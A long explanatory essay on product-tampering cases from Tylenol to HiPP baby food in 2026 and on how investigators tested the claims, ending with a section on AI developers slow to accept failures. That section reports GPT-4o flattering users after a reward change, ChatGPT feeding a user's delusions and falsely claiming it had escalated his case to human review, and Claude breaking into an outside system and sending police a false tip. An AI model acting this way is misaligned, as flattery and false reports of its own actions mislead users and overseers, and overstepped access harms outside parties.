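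Investigators who checked the distribution routes found no sign that the different batches had been in the same place at the same time. They thought it highly improbable that bottles poisoned earlier in the supply chain would all reach different Chicago-area shops within about 30 hours. Michael Demetrio, a lawyer for two of the victims' families, had a strong incentive to blame the company, but after nine years of work on the case his firm also believed that somebody had poisoned the capsules at the shops. His colleagues timed themselves and found that most could open a capsule, empty it and put it back together in about 30 seconds. The case for tampering at the shops is therefore strong, but it rests on inference. Police have never charged anyone with the murders. James Lewis, who demanded $1 million from the company to "stop the killing," went to prison for attempted extortion and died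 in 2023.

The handling of the returned capsules is harder to defend. Johnson & Johnson tested more than 10 million of them at its own distribution center while investigators were still considering whether a disgruntled employee was the killer. The company then burned them. Rosen and Demetrio have both questioned why the authorities gave a company this role in an investigation of its own product.

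Collins replied that law enforcement had approved the burning, that task force members had monitored the whole process, and that the company feared thieves would sell the capsules on the black market. James Zagel, who ran the Illinois state police, testified in 1983 that he had approved the testing and that the task force had helped plan it, so the company did not act without the investigators' knowledge. Outsiders still can't repeat the tests, though they could have if the company had handed over even a modest sample. Investigators did keep some of the poisoned bottles and, according to WTTW, later recovered DNA from them that did not match Lewis.

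#### The death that ended the capsules

In February 1986, 23-year-old Diane Elsroth took a Tylenol capsule from a newly opened bottle that had been sealed, and died of cyanide poisoning. Her death set off that year's wave of tampering reports. Investigators found a second poisoned bottle in a nearby town.

The seals had helped sell the product, but they gave less protection than customers believed. Yonkers detectives found that they could take the seals off and put them back with a soldering iron so neatly that nobody could tell. The FBI suspected at one point that the killer had gone in through the bottom of the bottle. Tamper-evident packaging helps only if tampering leaves a trace that the customer notices, and an intact seal may make a customer less careful.

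Johnson & Johnson kept the packaging and stopped selling capsules that people could pull apart. Burke said he wished the company had never gone back to them. Elsroth's mother said the decision was "just three years too late." She had a point, because tablets were already on sale in 1982 and the company had urged customers to switch to them. The company brought capsules back because many customers preferred them and paid more for them.

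### Excedrin, 1986

Four months later, on June 5, Bruce Nickell came home from work in Auburn, Washington, with a headache, took Excedrin and collapsed. He died in hospital, and his death certificate gave emphysema as the cause, according to the reference site Dummies.

Six days later, Sue Snow, a bank manager, took two Excedrin capsules and died. During the autopsy, an assistant medical examiner noticed a smell of bitter almonds, which is characteristic of cyanide, and tests confirmed the poison was present. Three capsules left in Snow's bottle also contained cyanide. The manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, withdrew Excedrin capsules nationwide.

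Neither the hospital nor the medical examiner reopened Nickell's case. On June 17 his widow, Stella Nickell, told police that her husband had also died suddenly after taking Excedrin. (Some accounts give June 19, but by then the laboratory had preliminary results.) He had already been buried, but a blood sample had been kept because he was a registered organ donor, so investigators could test for cyanide without digging up the body. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Cyanide Victim Suspected* reported that tissue tests indicated cyanide and that a bottle from his widow contained a poisoned capsule.

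Stella Nickell knew about the cyanide because she had put it there. She stood to collect an extra $100,000 in life insurance if her husband's death was ruled accidental, and murder by an unknown poisoner would have counted as an accident. But doctors had attributed his death to emphysema, which would not have qualified. She had repeatedly disputed that finding even before Snow died, and the doctors did not change their minds.

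Nickell was right that the capsules were poisoned but lied about where the poison came from, and two details exposed the lie. The FBI's laboratory identified green flecks in the capsules as a product for killing algae in aquariums, and Nickell kept an aquarium. She had also given police two poisoned bottles she said she had bought at different times and places. The FDA examined more than 740,000 capsules and found only five poisoned bottles in all, so she was unlikely to have bought two by chance.

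If each bottle held about 50 capsules, the FDA had looked at around 15,000 bottles, of which about one in 3,000 was poisoned. The chance of buying two poisoned bottles on separate occasions would be around one in nine million. This rough estimate assumes that the poisoned bottles were scattered at random, which they were not. It was a good reason to investigate Nickell, though it cannot measure the probability that she was guilty.

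Nickell's daughter testified that her mother had thought the Tylenol murders "would be very easy to re-enact," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). A jury convicted Nickell in May 1988, and a judge sentenced her to 90 years.

The mistaken diagnosis may have led to Snow's death. On one account, Stella Nickell put poisoned bottles in the shops only after the doctors blamed emphysema, because she needed a second victim to make them reconsider. Investigators also considered whether she had planned from the start to disguise the murder as the work of a random poisoner, in which case the bottles may already have been on the shelves when the doctors made their diagnosis. Either way, a prompt cyanide test on Bruce Nickell might have led to a warning before June 11.

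### HiPP baby food, 2026

On March 27, 2026, somebody emailed HiPP, the German baby food company, demanding €2 million by April 2. The sender threatened to poison two jars in each of three particular supermarkets, one each in Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, if HiPP did not pay. These details come from the Austrian newspaper Die Presse, as cited in ARY News' *Poisoned baby food was part of attempted extortion, German producer says* (2026), a Reuters story.

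The email went to a shared mailbox that HiPP staff checked "at long but regular intervals," the company said in a statement to Global News (*Austrian police arrest man after rat poison found in baby food jars*, 2026). The email was discovered on April 16, two weeks after the deadline. HiPP said it informed the police as soon as it became aware of the message.

By April 18, police had a jar from a Spar supermarket in Eisenstadt, in eastern Austria, that tested positive for rat poison. HiPP recalled all its jars from Spar's Austrian shops, and Czech and Slovak retailers took all of the brand's jars off sale. Police recovered five jars before any child ate from them. DW's *Rat poison found in baby food, extortion suspected* (2026) reports that they found one near Eisenstadt, two in the Czech city of Brno and two in Dunajská Streda, Slovakia.

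The email contained nearly everything needed to find the jars. It specified how many to look for and which shops to check, and, according to Czech media, it mentioned the white sticker with a red circle that marked the poisoned jars. If somebody had read it on March 27, police could have watched the three shops before the deadline. Nobody has said publicly when the jars went onto the shelves, so how long customers were exposed is unknown. Leaving the email unanswered may also have made matters worse, since a blackmailer may take silence as a refusal.

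No child is known to have fallen ill. The jar from Eisenstadt contained 15 micrograms of poison, which would have harmed a child's health but not threatened their life, according to an expert report described in medianet's *Hipp-Rückruf* (2026). As of October, police had not found the sixth jar, which they believe the Eisenstadt shop sold.

On May 2, Austrian police arrested a 39-year-old former HiPP employee, who denies any involvement. Kurier's *Hipp-Erpressung* (2026) reported that in June an expert compared rat poison seized in the investigation with the contents of the jar and found them similar. Prosecutors have said that the concentration and proportions are comparable but that this does not prove it is the same poison. A court released the suspect from custody in mid-October, took away his passport and set conditions on where he lives. Knauth (2026) reports in *Hipp-Erpressungsfall*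 that he remains under strong suspicion and that the court was expecting an indictment.

The case is also a warning against trusting the trade saying that people who phone in threats don't carry them out. DW lists four earlier attempts to extort money with baby food. In three of them, in Britain in 1988–89 and 2018 and in Germany in 2017, the blackmailer had put razor blades, metal, antifreeze or other chemicals in jars. In the fourth, in Poland in 2025, police found no contaminated products. Notorious cases are much more likely to involve real poison than threats that get no publicity, so three in four can't be taken as the rate for all threats. But a company that ignored such threats because of the saying would have been badly wrong several times.

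### Why people missed the danger

**Nobody was checking the channel.** HiPP's shared mailbox is the clearest example, but a company can also collect complaints without learning from them. In the families' lawsuit over the Tylenol deaths, Johnson & Johnson turned over records of nearly 300 complaints about tampering, mix-ups or contamination, all made before the killings. Demetrio told the Tribune that the complaints should have alerted the company. Collins said that the company's executives had asked themselves whether they could have foreseen the murders and had never found a convincing reason to think so.

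The complaints alone are weak evidence against the company. "Mix-ups" covers many harmless errors, and 300 is a small number for a brand that sold tens of millions of bottles. The packaging gives the families a better argument. In 1982 McNeil was already selling Tylenol to hospitals in tamper-evident packages, so it knew how to seal a bottle, and Collins said it had been considering such measures for years. The company settled with all seven families in 1991 without admitting wrongdoing.

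**Doctors first assumed natural causes.** That was sensible, because heart attacks and emphysema kill far more people than poisoned painkillers do. It matters more whether anyone keeps looking. Kim had told the Janus family that the cause needed more investigation, and after two more patients arrived he spent the evening calling poison centers. In Nickell's case, the cause on the death certificate stood for twelve days, and correcting it would have taken even longer without the stored blood sample.

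An explanation also tends to survive when everyone who could challenge it relies on the same person. Collins had to ask other people whether the plant used cyanide, and for several hours he believed their mistaken answer. He could have found out by walking through the building next door. Reporters, in turn, relied on what the company told them.

**On September 29, no doctor or detective saw more than part of the pattern of Tylenol poisonings.** Victims from different households fell ill in different towns with separate police forces, and officials in more than one county handled the deaths. On September 30, managers at McNeil's headquarters covered the walls of a room with sheets of paper listing victims, batch numbers and shops, because they were getting much of their information from journalists who called for comment.

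Johnson & Johnson soon knew more than the authorities. It sent local lawyers to the morgue and the hospitals, and one of them, Paul Noland, later said, "We had more facts than anybody." On October 1 a company attorney went to the Elmhurst police, who were investigating McFarland's death, to share what he had found out. He was right about everything except the brand of the bottle in which she had carried her capsules. The detective on the case, Jim O'Brien, told the FBI that most of what he knew about her death came from the coroner and a company lawyer. He also worried that the lawyer might be destroying fingerprints.

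## How were false tampering claims exposed, and what did believing them cost?

HiPP received one true warning, which nobody read for twenty days. In June 1993, by contrast, Pepsi-Cola faced more than 60 reports in nine days, from across the United States, of syringes and other objects in its drinks, and investigators could not prove any of them. Pepsi refused to recall its cans, and most people in public relations thought it had done well. Gerber, the baby food company, also refused a recall in 1986 after reports of glass in its jars, although some of the jars did contain glass. In 1989, a scare over Chilean grapes led to a national import ban, and people still disagree about whether anyone had poisoned the fruit.

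### Pepsi, 1993

On the night of June 8, Earl Triplett, 82, of Fircrest, near Tacoma, Washington, opened a can from a 24-pack, poured half into a cup for his wife Mary, 79, and drank the rest through a straw. The next morning he looked inside the can for a contest word and found a syringe. Time's *A Weird Case, Baby?* reports that the couple called their lawyer, who called the press and local health officials. On June 11 a woman ten miles away reported a second syringe.

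What officials and the company knew changed almost daily after that. Holmes (1993), who covered the case for the public relations trade, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Plans No Recall of Drinks as Reports of Syringes Spread* supply much of this sequence:

| Date | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, June 13 | Two reports, both involving the same regional bottler; no injuries; no contamination in the first laboratory analysis | The FDA advised people in the bottler's territory to pour the drink into a glass |
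| Tuesday, June 15 | At least a dozen complaints in nine states; no confirmed case from an unopened container | Pepsi ruled out a recall and the FDA agreed; the FDA announced the first arrest |
| Thursday, June 17 | More than 60 reports, none of them proved; at least six arrests and six retractions | The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, blamed copycats and promised to prosecute false claims |

On June 13, sabotage at one plant was still a reasonable theory, and the FDA limited its warning to the places that Alpac, the bottler, supplied. By Wednesday, people in at least 23 states had reported finding needles or syringes, and a saboteur at Alpac could not have reached most of those states.

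#### Why the reports were hard to believe

Pepsi's filling lines left almost no time for anyone to put a syringe in a can. The Los Angeles Times reported that the machinery turned each can upside down, then set it upright for less than a second before filling and sealing it. The company had about 400 plants and had filled some of the suspect cans six months apart.

For all the reports to be true, saboteurs would have had to get syringes into cans despite the machinery at many plants over half a year. The timing is even harder to explain, because if syringes had been going into cans since the winter, somebody would probably have found one before the Tripletts were in the news.

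Much of this argument came from Pepsi, which had a strong interest in making it. The Independent's *Pepsi fights to stem consumer panic over 'tampering'* quoted the company as "99.999 per cent certain" that nobody had tampered with the drinks at its plants. But FDA inspectors were also opening cans, and neither they nor Pepsi's staff found a syringe or needle in any.

#### The decision not to recall

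Pepsi considered a voluntary recall. Its spokesman, Andrew Giangola, told Holmes the company decided against one because the FDA had said there was no health risk. Jack Levin, a criminologist at Northeastern University, suggested at the time that Pepsi should have recalled the drink, and said it had not persuaded the public "that it cared as much about customers as money." Holmes wrote that such comments looked "less than brilliant with hindsight."

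It is unfair to judge Levin's view with hindsight, but the decision was also reasonable given what Pepsi knew that Tuesday. Nobody had reported an injury in the first cases, and the FDA's laboratory had found the two Washington needles free of contamination. People could protect themselves by pouring the drink into a glass, whereas no Tylenol customer in 1982 could have seen cyanide in a capsule. But the FDA had advised this only in Alpac's territory, and complaints were already arriving from elsewhere. Two people in New York and Illinois later said they had swallowed pins or pricked their tongue, so the advice would have been worth repeating nationally.

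#### Footage and confessions

Pepsi sent television stations a film of its canning process, with an explanation of why nothing could get into the cans. Then a surveillance camera in a supermarket in Aurora, Colorado, recorded a shopper who appeared to be putting a syringe into a can of Diet Pepsi. The company sent out copies of that tape too.

The supermarket tape could explain only one can. *The Great Pepsi Panic* reports that the picture was blurred and that the woman's lawyer later disputed it. But the tape showed viewers how a syringe could get into a can after somebody opened it, which a film of a factory could not show. *Time* reported that a store camera had also caught a man in South Carolina.

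Meanwhile, people were taking their stories back. The Deseret News described several of the first cases:

- Police in Williamsport, Pennsylvania, arrested a man whom they accused of taking a needle out of the trash and claiming it came from a can.
- A woman in Davis, California, admitted that she had broken a sewing needle and put two pieces in her Pepsi.
- A woman in Marine City, Michigan, told police she had lied to protect her husband, who said he had found a syringe.
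- A woman in Illinois said the needle that stuck her tongue "may have fallen off an article of clothing," which would make hers a mistaken report and not a hoax.

Within nine days the authorities had arrested more than a dozen people, but most of the complaints still had no individual explanation. Investigators had good reason to think the whole wave was false, because no cause could have produced all of it, but they had not shown that each person who complained was lying.

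#### The first can

Nobody has ever explained the Tripletts' syringe. During the scare, the Los Angeles Times and CBS, quoting unnamed FDA sources, suggested that it belonged to a diabetic relative. The couple's lawyer, Frank Ladenburg, replied that the only relative who fit was their daughter's mother-in-law, who had last visited eleven years earlier and was in a hospital when Earl found the syringe. The FDA phoned the couple to apologize and said it did not know where the story had come from, according to The Seattle Times' *Fda Apologizes To Couple After Reports Question Original Pepsi- Scare Case* (1993).

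The can was a Diet Pepsi, but the Tripletts had bought regular Pepsi. Ladenburg said that FDA officials recovered all 24 cans from the pack, opened and unopened, and counted 23 regular and one diet. If that is right, the diet can was not an extra one left in the kitchen, although somebody could have swapped it for a regular one. But the can had stood open overnight, and neither of the Tripletts had noticed a syringe while pouring half of it out. Snopes adds that the needle was bent the way insulin users learn to bend theirs before throwing them away.

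On June 17, Kessler said only that none of the reports could be proved, which was true of the Tripletts' too. Pepsi went further the following Monday in an advertisement in *USA Today*, *The New York Times* and about a dozen other papers: "As America now knows, those stories about Diet Pepsi were a hoax." The advertisement made no exception for the Tripletts, whose report had started the scare. The evidence that later claimants had copied the Tripletts did not show that the couple had made anything up.

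#### What it cost

Holmes reported that PepsiCo's share price fell almost a dollar in the first few days, but early research found little or no effect on sales. A few small supermarkets took Pepsi off their shelves, but no large chain did. Millman later put the damage much higher, at $35 million, in *Pepsi Syringe Hoax Costs the Company $35 Million*. That figure may include the cost of fighting the scare as well as lost sales.

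### Gerber, 1984 and 1986

In October 1984, Gerber recalled 550,000 jars of apple-plum and apple-cherry juice after glass turned up in some jars bought in Rhode Island. Associated Press' *More Glass Reported Found in Gerber Baby Food* (1986) mentioned that recall sixteen months later, when parents in at least eight states were again reporting glass. This time Gerber argued that the cases were isolated and tried to keep its jars on sale.

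Some of the glass reported in Gerber baby food was real. In Swainsboro, Georgia, a sheriff's deputy found slivers in two jars, and the sheriff told residents to stop using Gerber's bottled food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glass Slivers Discovered in Gerber Baby Food Jars*. The FDA followed up nine complaints in four states and confirmed glass in one Georgia incident, in two of the three jars a customer had handed in. The jars held different foods, and other samples from the same lots were clean, so a fault in one production run was unlikely.

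Emil Corwin, an FDA spokesman, said glass could also get into a jar when a parent opened it. When a jar breaks in transit, fragments can cling to the outside of the jars around it. Intact jars are vacuum-sealed, so air rushes in when the seal is broken and can carry a fragment with it. A parent could therefore open a sealed jar, find glass in it and report it honestly, even though the jar had left the factory in perfect condition. The FDA told shoppers to avoid jars that were sticky or stained on the outside.

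#### Maryland's ban

Maryland's governor, Harry Hughes, ordered Gerber's strained peaches off the shelves after the state received eight reports and confirmed glass in two jars. Stars and Stripes dates the order to Friday, February 21. The Los Angeles Times later implied it came on the 23rd, but the earlier date must be right because Stars and Stripes reported the order in its issue of the 23rd.

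Maryland was the only one of the 13 states with reports at that point to stop sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baby Food Ban Stirs Suit* (1986). Gerber's director of quality control said the order could "only unnecessarily frighten young mothers." The company sued for $150 million and accused the state of creating a "climate of fear and confusion."

Gerber had a good argument that the glass had not come from its factory. On the day of the order, the FDA said it had examined more than 6,000 unopened jars of various Gerber products in 24 hours and found no glass. All of the roughly two dozen complaints it had investigated involved jars that were already opened. Some of these jars did contain glass, but some also showed damage consistent with rough handling.

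But Hughes had a reason too. The two bad jars in Maryland held the same product and came from different counties. Either a factory fault or a careless delivery route would produce that pattern. The ban covered only one flavor, so parents could buy another while the state learned more. Hughes lifted it on March 14, three weeks after imposing it, when federal tests indicated that the glass did not come from a manufacturing defect. Gerber dropped its lawsuit later that month, the Los Angeles Times reported.

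#### Clean jars that stayed off the shelves

Stores sometimes kept baby food off their shelves even after tests found nothing wrong with it. In Escondido, California, a mother found something shiny and gritty in two baby dinners, one made by Gerber and the other by Beechnut. San Diego County health officials tested her samples and other jars and found no foreign matter in any. The Food Basket chain had already removed about 2,000 jars, and it said it would keep both dinners off its shelves until it heard from the FDA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *County Health Officials Satisfied*.

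The mother had also taken her eight-month-old to an emergency room, where she said doctors found blood in the child's stool. The hospital would not comment. The county's tests were good evidence that the food was safe, but they could not show what was wrong with the baby. Holmes writes that some parents apparently fed slivers of glass to their infants to strengthen their claims against Gerber.

People in 30 states reported glass in more than 250 jars. The FDA inspected 40,000 sealed jars and found specks in nine, none larger than a grain of sand.

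#### Did being right protect Gerber?

Gerber was probably right that its factories were not the source of the glass. It had a weaker case if it wanted parents to conclude that their jars were free of glass, since state and federal laboratories had found glass in some jars. A parent who finds glass in baby food cares little whether it got there in the factory or during shipping.

Gerber's reputation survived. A company history, *Gerber Products Company*, credits it with a 71% share of the American baby food market despite the scares of 1984 and 1986. Its shares jumped to $52 in September 1986, when Quaker Oats disclosed that it had bought almost 5% of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Quaker Oats Reports Buying 5% Stake in Gerber Products*. That jump reflected hopes of a takeover more than parents' opinions. Gerber also reported sales of $967.9 million for the year ended March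 31, 1986, but the 1986 scare affected only the last six weeks or so of that year.

None of this shows that fighting was the better policy, because Gerber also kept its dominant position after the 1984 recall. A brand that big may be able to survive either response, and we can't tell from the figures how much was due to the lawsuit and how much to having few strong competitors.

### Chilean grapes, 1989

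On March 2, 1989, an anonymous man phoned the US embassy in Santiago and said he had injected cyanide into fruit bound for the United States and Japan. He wanted to draw attention to the poor living conditions of Chilean workers. US Customs held Chilean fruit at the ports over the weekend. On March 6, having found no poisoned fruit, the FDA declared the call a hoax and had most of the fruit released.

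A second call came two days later. The man insisted it was not a hoax and said he had access to orchards, storage facilities and shipping points. *United States Bans Chilean Fruit After Cyanide Scare* (Barrett, 2023) presents this call as a response to the FDA's announcement. The State Department still thought it was a hoax, but the FDA stepped up its inspections.

The *Almeria Star* reached Philadelphia on March 11 with about 365,000 crates of fruit. The next day, after inspectors had looked through about 1,200 crates, one noticed two grapes with what looked like puncture marks and white rings around them. A third grape in the crate had a small slit. The FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed the first two grapes, added acid and held a strip of paper treated to turn blue in cyanide gas above the mixture. The paper turned blue twice. A chemical test on the liquid then measured 0.003 milligrams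 of cyanide.

Barrett estimates that it takes 25 milligrams to make an adult sick, more than 8,000 times the amount found in the two grapes. The grapes had probably contained more at first, because cyanide escapes from fruit. In later experiments, grapes kept between less than 1% and more than 9% of what researchers injected. But even if these two had kept only 1%, the original dose would have been about 0.3 milligrams. The FDA was worried about what might be in the rest of the fruit.

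Early on March 13 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, barred all Chilean fruit from the country, told shops to remove and destroy what they had, and warned the public not to eat any. The suspension lasted five days. After that, industry inspectors under FDA supervision checked samples of arriving and stored fruit until mid-April, and nobody found another poisoned piece.

#### The cost

Chile's exporters estimated the loss to the country's economy at $333 million. Most of this was the gap between their expected and actual sales in 1989, and the rest was expenses such as destroying fruit. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeated the figure in its review *Food Tampering* (1990) but did not check it. Barrett puts the loss at $200 million or more and says 20,000 Chileans were out of work within two weeks.

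Exports to the United States reached a record the following year, so American shoppers had not permanently turned against Chilean fruit. But the recovery did little for pickers who had lost their wages in the middle of the 1989 season.

#### The argument over the test

Critics of the ban have several reasons to doubt that anyone poisoned the grapes in Chile:

- The FDA's laboratory in Cincinnati tested some of the leftover liquid and could not confirm the cyanide.
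- The third grape, the rest of the bunch and the packaging also tested negative, although cyanide can spread from one grape to its neighbors.
- The Philadelphia laboratory kept neither of the two punctured grapes whole, and its analysts took three days to complete their worksheets.
- Chilean researchers concluded that somebody must have injected the grapes no more than four hours before the test. If so, it happened in Philadelphia, long after the ship had left Chile.

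Barrett points out that laboratories use cyanide to calibrate instruments and prepare samples that should test positive, so the FDA could have contaminated the grapes itself.

GAO hired four outside chemists to investigate, and they sided with the laboratory. They thought a false positive "extremely unlikely," because nothing else known to occur in grapes produces the same result in both tests. Four analysts had smelled cyanide when they added acid to this sample, and none had smelled it in about 1,000 others. A different analyst had prepared the deliberately poisoned samples at a fume hood in another part of the laboratory. The four-hour estimate came from unrefrigerated grapes, but the ship's fruit was refrigerated. In other studies, grapes still contained cyanide as long as three weeks after injection.

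The chemists also offered an explanation for the Cincinnati result. Analysts in Philadelphia had added an alkali to stop the cyanide from turning into gas, which turned the liquid green. When the liquid reached Cincinnati it was purple again, perhaps because it had become acidic and the cyanide had escaped on the way. The explanation is chemically plausible, but nobody can now confirm it.

GAO's review provides strong evidence that the sample contained cyanide, but much weaker evidence about who put it there. The chemists did not consider whether a crime had taken place, and they called accidental contamination in the laboratory "remote" but could not rule it out.

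The odds of finding the grapes are also troubling. If only one crate on the ship held poisoned fruit, inspectors had about a 1 in 300 chance of opening it, since they opened 1,200 of 365,000 crates. They may have been lucky, or there may have been more poisoned fruit on the ship, which the FDA turned away after inspecting only a small part of the cargo. The cyanide may also have got onto the grapes after someone selected them for inspection. Some people suspected that the FDA had received a tip about the ship, but GAO found no evidence of one.

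About 2,400 Chilean growers and exporters, along with several other firms, sued the US government and lost in 1995 by seven votes to six. Judge Stapleton (1995), in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America*, did not rule on the test but assumed for the sake of argument that all the growers' allegations were true. The majority held that the growers' losses came from Young's decision, and that the law protects such policy decisions from damages claims even if the information behind them was bad. Roth's dissent, in *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States*, objected to "cloaking" a decision that resulted from negligent laboratory work.

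#### Was the ban justified?

Young had more evidence than two grapes. A caller had twice said that the fruit contained cyanide, and a laboratory then found cyanide in fruit that looked as if somebody had pierced it. American law required the FDA to refuse food that appeared to be poisoned, and testing all the fruit for cyanide would have destroyed it. Young knew that the Cincinnati laboratory had not confirmed the result, but people would have kept eating Chilean fruit while he waited for better evidence.

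Given the evidence he had, he was clearly right to turn away the ship, and pausing other shipments for a few days was reasonable. The FDA had done much the same in two earlier scares and found no poison in either. In 1978 it held a shipment of Israeli oranges for four days and examined 77,000 of them for mercury. In 1985 it barred tea from Sri Lanka for four months after a threat.

The order to destroy everything already in the shops is harder to defend. The FDA's inspection plan, published on March 17, required checks on only 1% of the fruit that had left Chile by February 20, compared with 5% of later shipments. So within four days the agency was treating the older fruit as less of a risk. It could have told shops to hold that fruit until the plan was published. Some would have rotted, but some could have gone back on sale, and the FDA would have had more to test.

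In *Poisoned grapes, mad cows and protectionism*, Engel (2001) argues that the ban on Chilean grapes may count as protectionist under a definition he proposes. The grapes arrive when American ones are out of season, which makes a plot to help American growers less likely. But officials may find it easier to be cautious when most of the cost falls on farmers abroad.

### Wendy's, 2005

In March 2005, Anna Ayala said she had bitten into part of a human finger in a bowl of chili at a Wendy's restaurant in San Jose, California. The finger was real, so investigators had to find out whose it was.

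Wendy's checked the restaurant's workers, and none was missing a finger. None of its suppliers had a record of a hand injury that could explain the finger. Tests then indicated that it had not gone through the chili's hours of cooking. After a tip, police traced it to a man who had lost it in an accident at work and knew Ayala's husband. The couple pleaded guilty that September, and a judge later sentenced Ayala to nine years in prison.

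Wendy's said the publicity had cost it about $2.5 million in sales. Restaurant workers in the area lost hours because customers stayed away. The supply-chain search had cleared the company fairly early, but customers had a better reason to believe it once police identified whose finger it was.

### The tests investigators used

Investigators can sometimes settle a case by examining a single object to see whether the story is physically possible. A woman in New York said she had opened a can of Diet Pepsi and found a dead mouse. FDA chemists compared the mouse's teeth with marks on the lid and found that it had bitten the edge of the opening, with its lower teeth on the inside and its upper teeth on the outside. The lid has no opening until somebody pulls the tab, so the mouse got in after the can was opened.

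The chemists used a similar argument about a man in Oklahoma City who burned his mouth on lye in a can of Pepsi in March 1993. In the laboratory, lye ate through such cans within hours, so it could not have been added at the factory. A court convicted the man of tampering on June 3, six days before Earl Triplett looked into his can. The man's burns were real, and a company that judged his report only by his injuries would have believed him.

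People may call something impossible only because they haven't thought of how it could happen. Few parents would guess that a sealed jar can suck in glass from another jar. Even manufacturers, who know their own processes best, can be wrong about them, as McNeil's executives were about the cyanide at their plant.

Investigators check whether a factory, batch, delivery route or shop connects the reports. The two jars in Escondido came from competing companies but had been in the same kitchen. The two cans in Washington came from the same bottler, while the later Pepsi reports had only news coverage in common. Park Dietz, a forensic psychiatrist who advised the FBI, told Holmes that each nationally publicized tampering case typically produces 30 more claims. Thirty reports after a broadcast may therefore add little evidence to the first one.

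A wave of false reports can start with a true one, or hide a true one that arrives later. Finding that publicity prompted most reports is a reason to be more skeptical of new complaints, but not to stop reading them.

**Does untouched stock show the same fault?** The FDA's search of 40,000 sealed Gerber jars is the largest test of this kind among these cases, but it could not rule out a rare fault. If one jar in 13,000 had contained a dangerous piece of glass, inspectors checking 40,000 jars at random would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The search therefore made a higher rate unlikely, but Gerber produced more than a billion jars a year, and one in 13,000 would be about 77,000 jars a year.

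The specks were more common. Nine jars in 40,000 had them, which would be about 225,000 jars a year if the sample was typical, so there were many for worried parents to find.

Searching sealed stock is also no use against somebody who poisons a few packages in one shop. In the Excedrin case, the FDA at least knew from the deaths that there was something to find.

**Does the account hold up under questioning?** At least six people had withdrawn their Pepsi stories by June 17, sooner than any laboratory could have examined their cans. Investigators can ask when the customer opened the package, who else was in the room, where the rest of the pack is and what happened to the object afterward, then check the answers against receipts or store camera footage.

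Questioning may not expose a liar who keeps to their story, as Stella Nickell did about her two bottles. It is even less useful when someone is honestly mistaken, because they have no lie to admit. The mother in Escondido could have answered every question truthfully and still been wrong about the glass.

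## When have AI developers been slow to accept real failures?

All of these tests begin after someone decides to investigate a report. In several AI cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer was slow to investigate or got the cause of the fault wrong.

Some developers didn't know anything had gone wrong. Others knew but had the wrong explanation. A few may have understood the problem and said little for legal reasons, though outsiders can rarely prove that. Better monitoring helps developers notice a fault, but it does little to help them explain it correctly.

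| Failure | First warning | First response | Time from the fault to a public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users, April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | OpenAI released the update | 5 days |
| ChatGPT feeds a user's delusion, May 2025 | The user's reports to support | Generic advice about settings | About 5 months |
| Grok brings up "white genocide," May 2025 | Posts that anyone could read | xAI blamed an unauthorized change | Less than 2 days |
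| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Posts that anyone could read | xAI removed posts | About 5 days |
| Claude gives worse answers, August 2025 | Users' complaints | Anthropic reported one fault | 6 weeks |
| Claude breaks into an outside system, January 2026 | Anthropic's own logs | Anthropic's first review missed it | About 8 months |
| Claude sends police a false tip, July 2026 | Anthropic's own logs | None for 72 days | 83 days |

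### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost any idea a user had, and some users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy."

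OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. The company has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals," and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

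OpenAI had some warning. Expert testers talk to each new model before release, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. None specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

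Asking whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like being flattered. The testers' unease was weaker evidence than it now seems, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out fine. But OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what bothered them with little harm. It had thought the update too subtle to announce, so no customer was waiting for it.

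OpenAI moved quickly after the release. It watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people.

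OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had said too little about the change. Users who thought ChatGPT had started behaving oddly that weekend had no easy way to learn that the model was new. The company promised to announce even small updates and to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release despite good measurements.

### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

ChatGPT still flattered users after OpenAI restored the old version. In May 2025, according to Michigan Public (2026), Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. He had used it for ordinary queries for a couple of years, but this conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told him that he was developing a new way of understanding the world.

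Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had found a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

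Brooks repeatedly complained to OpenAI's support staff. He described the psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript and the company's replies. He found the replies largely generic or misdirected. They offered advice on personalization settings, and nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team.

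ChatGPT had meanwhile given Brooks a false account of what was happening to his complaint. When he realized it had been feeding his delusions, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI." It later added that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident." ChatGPT had no way to do either. Its answers were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed it had not.

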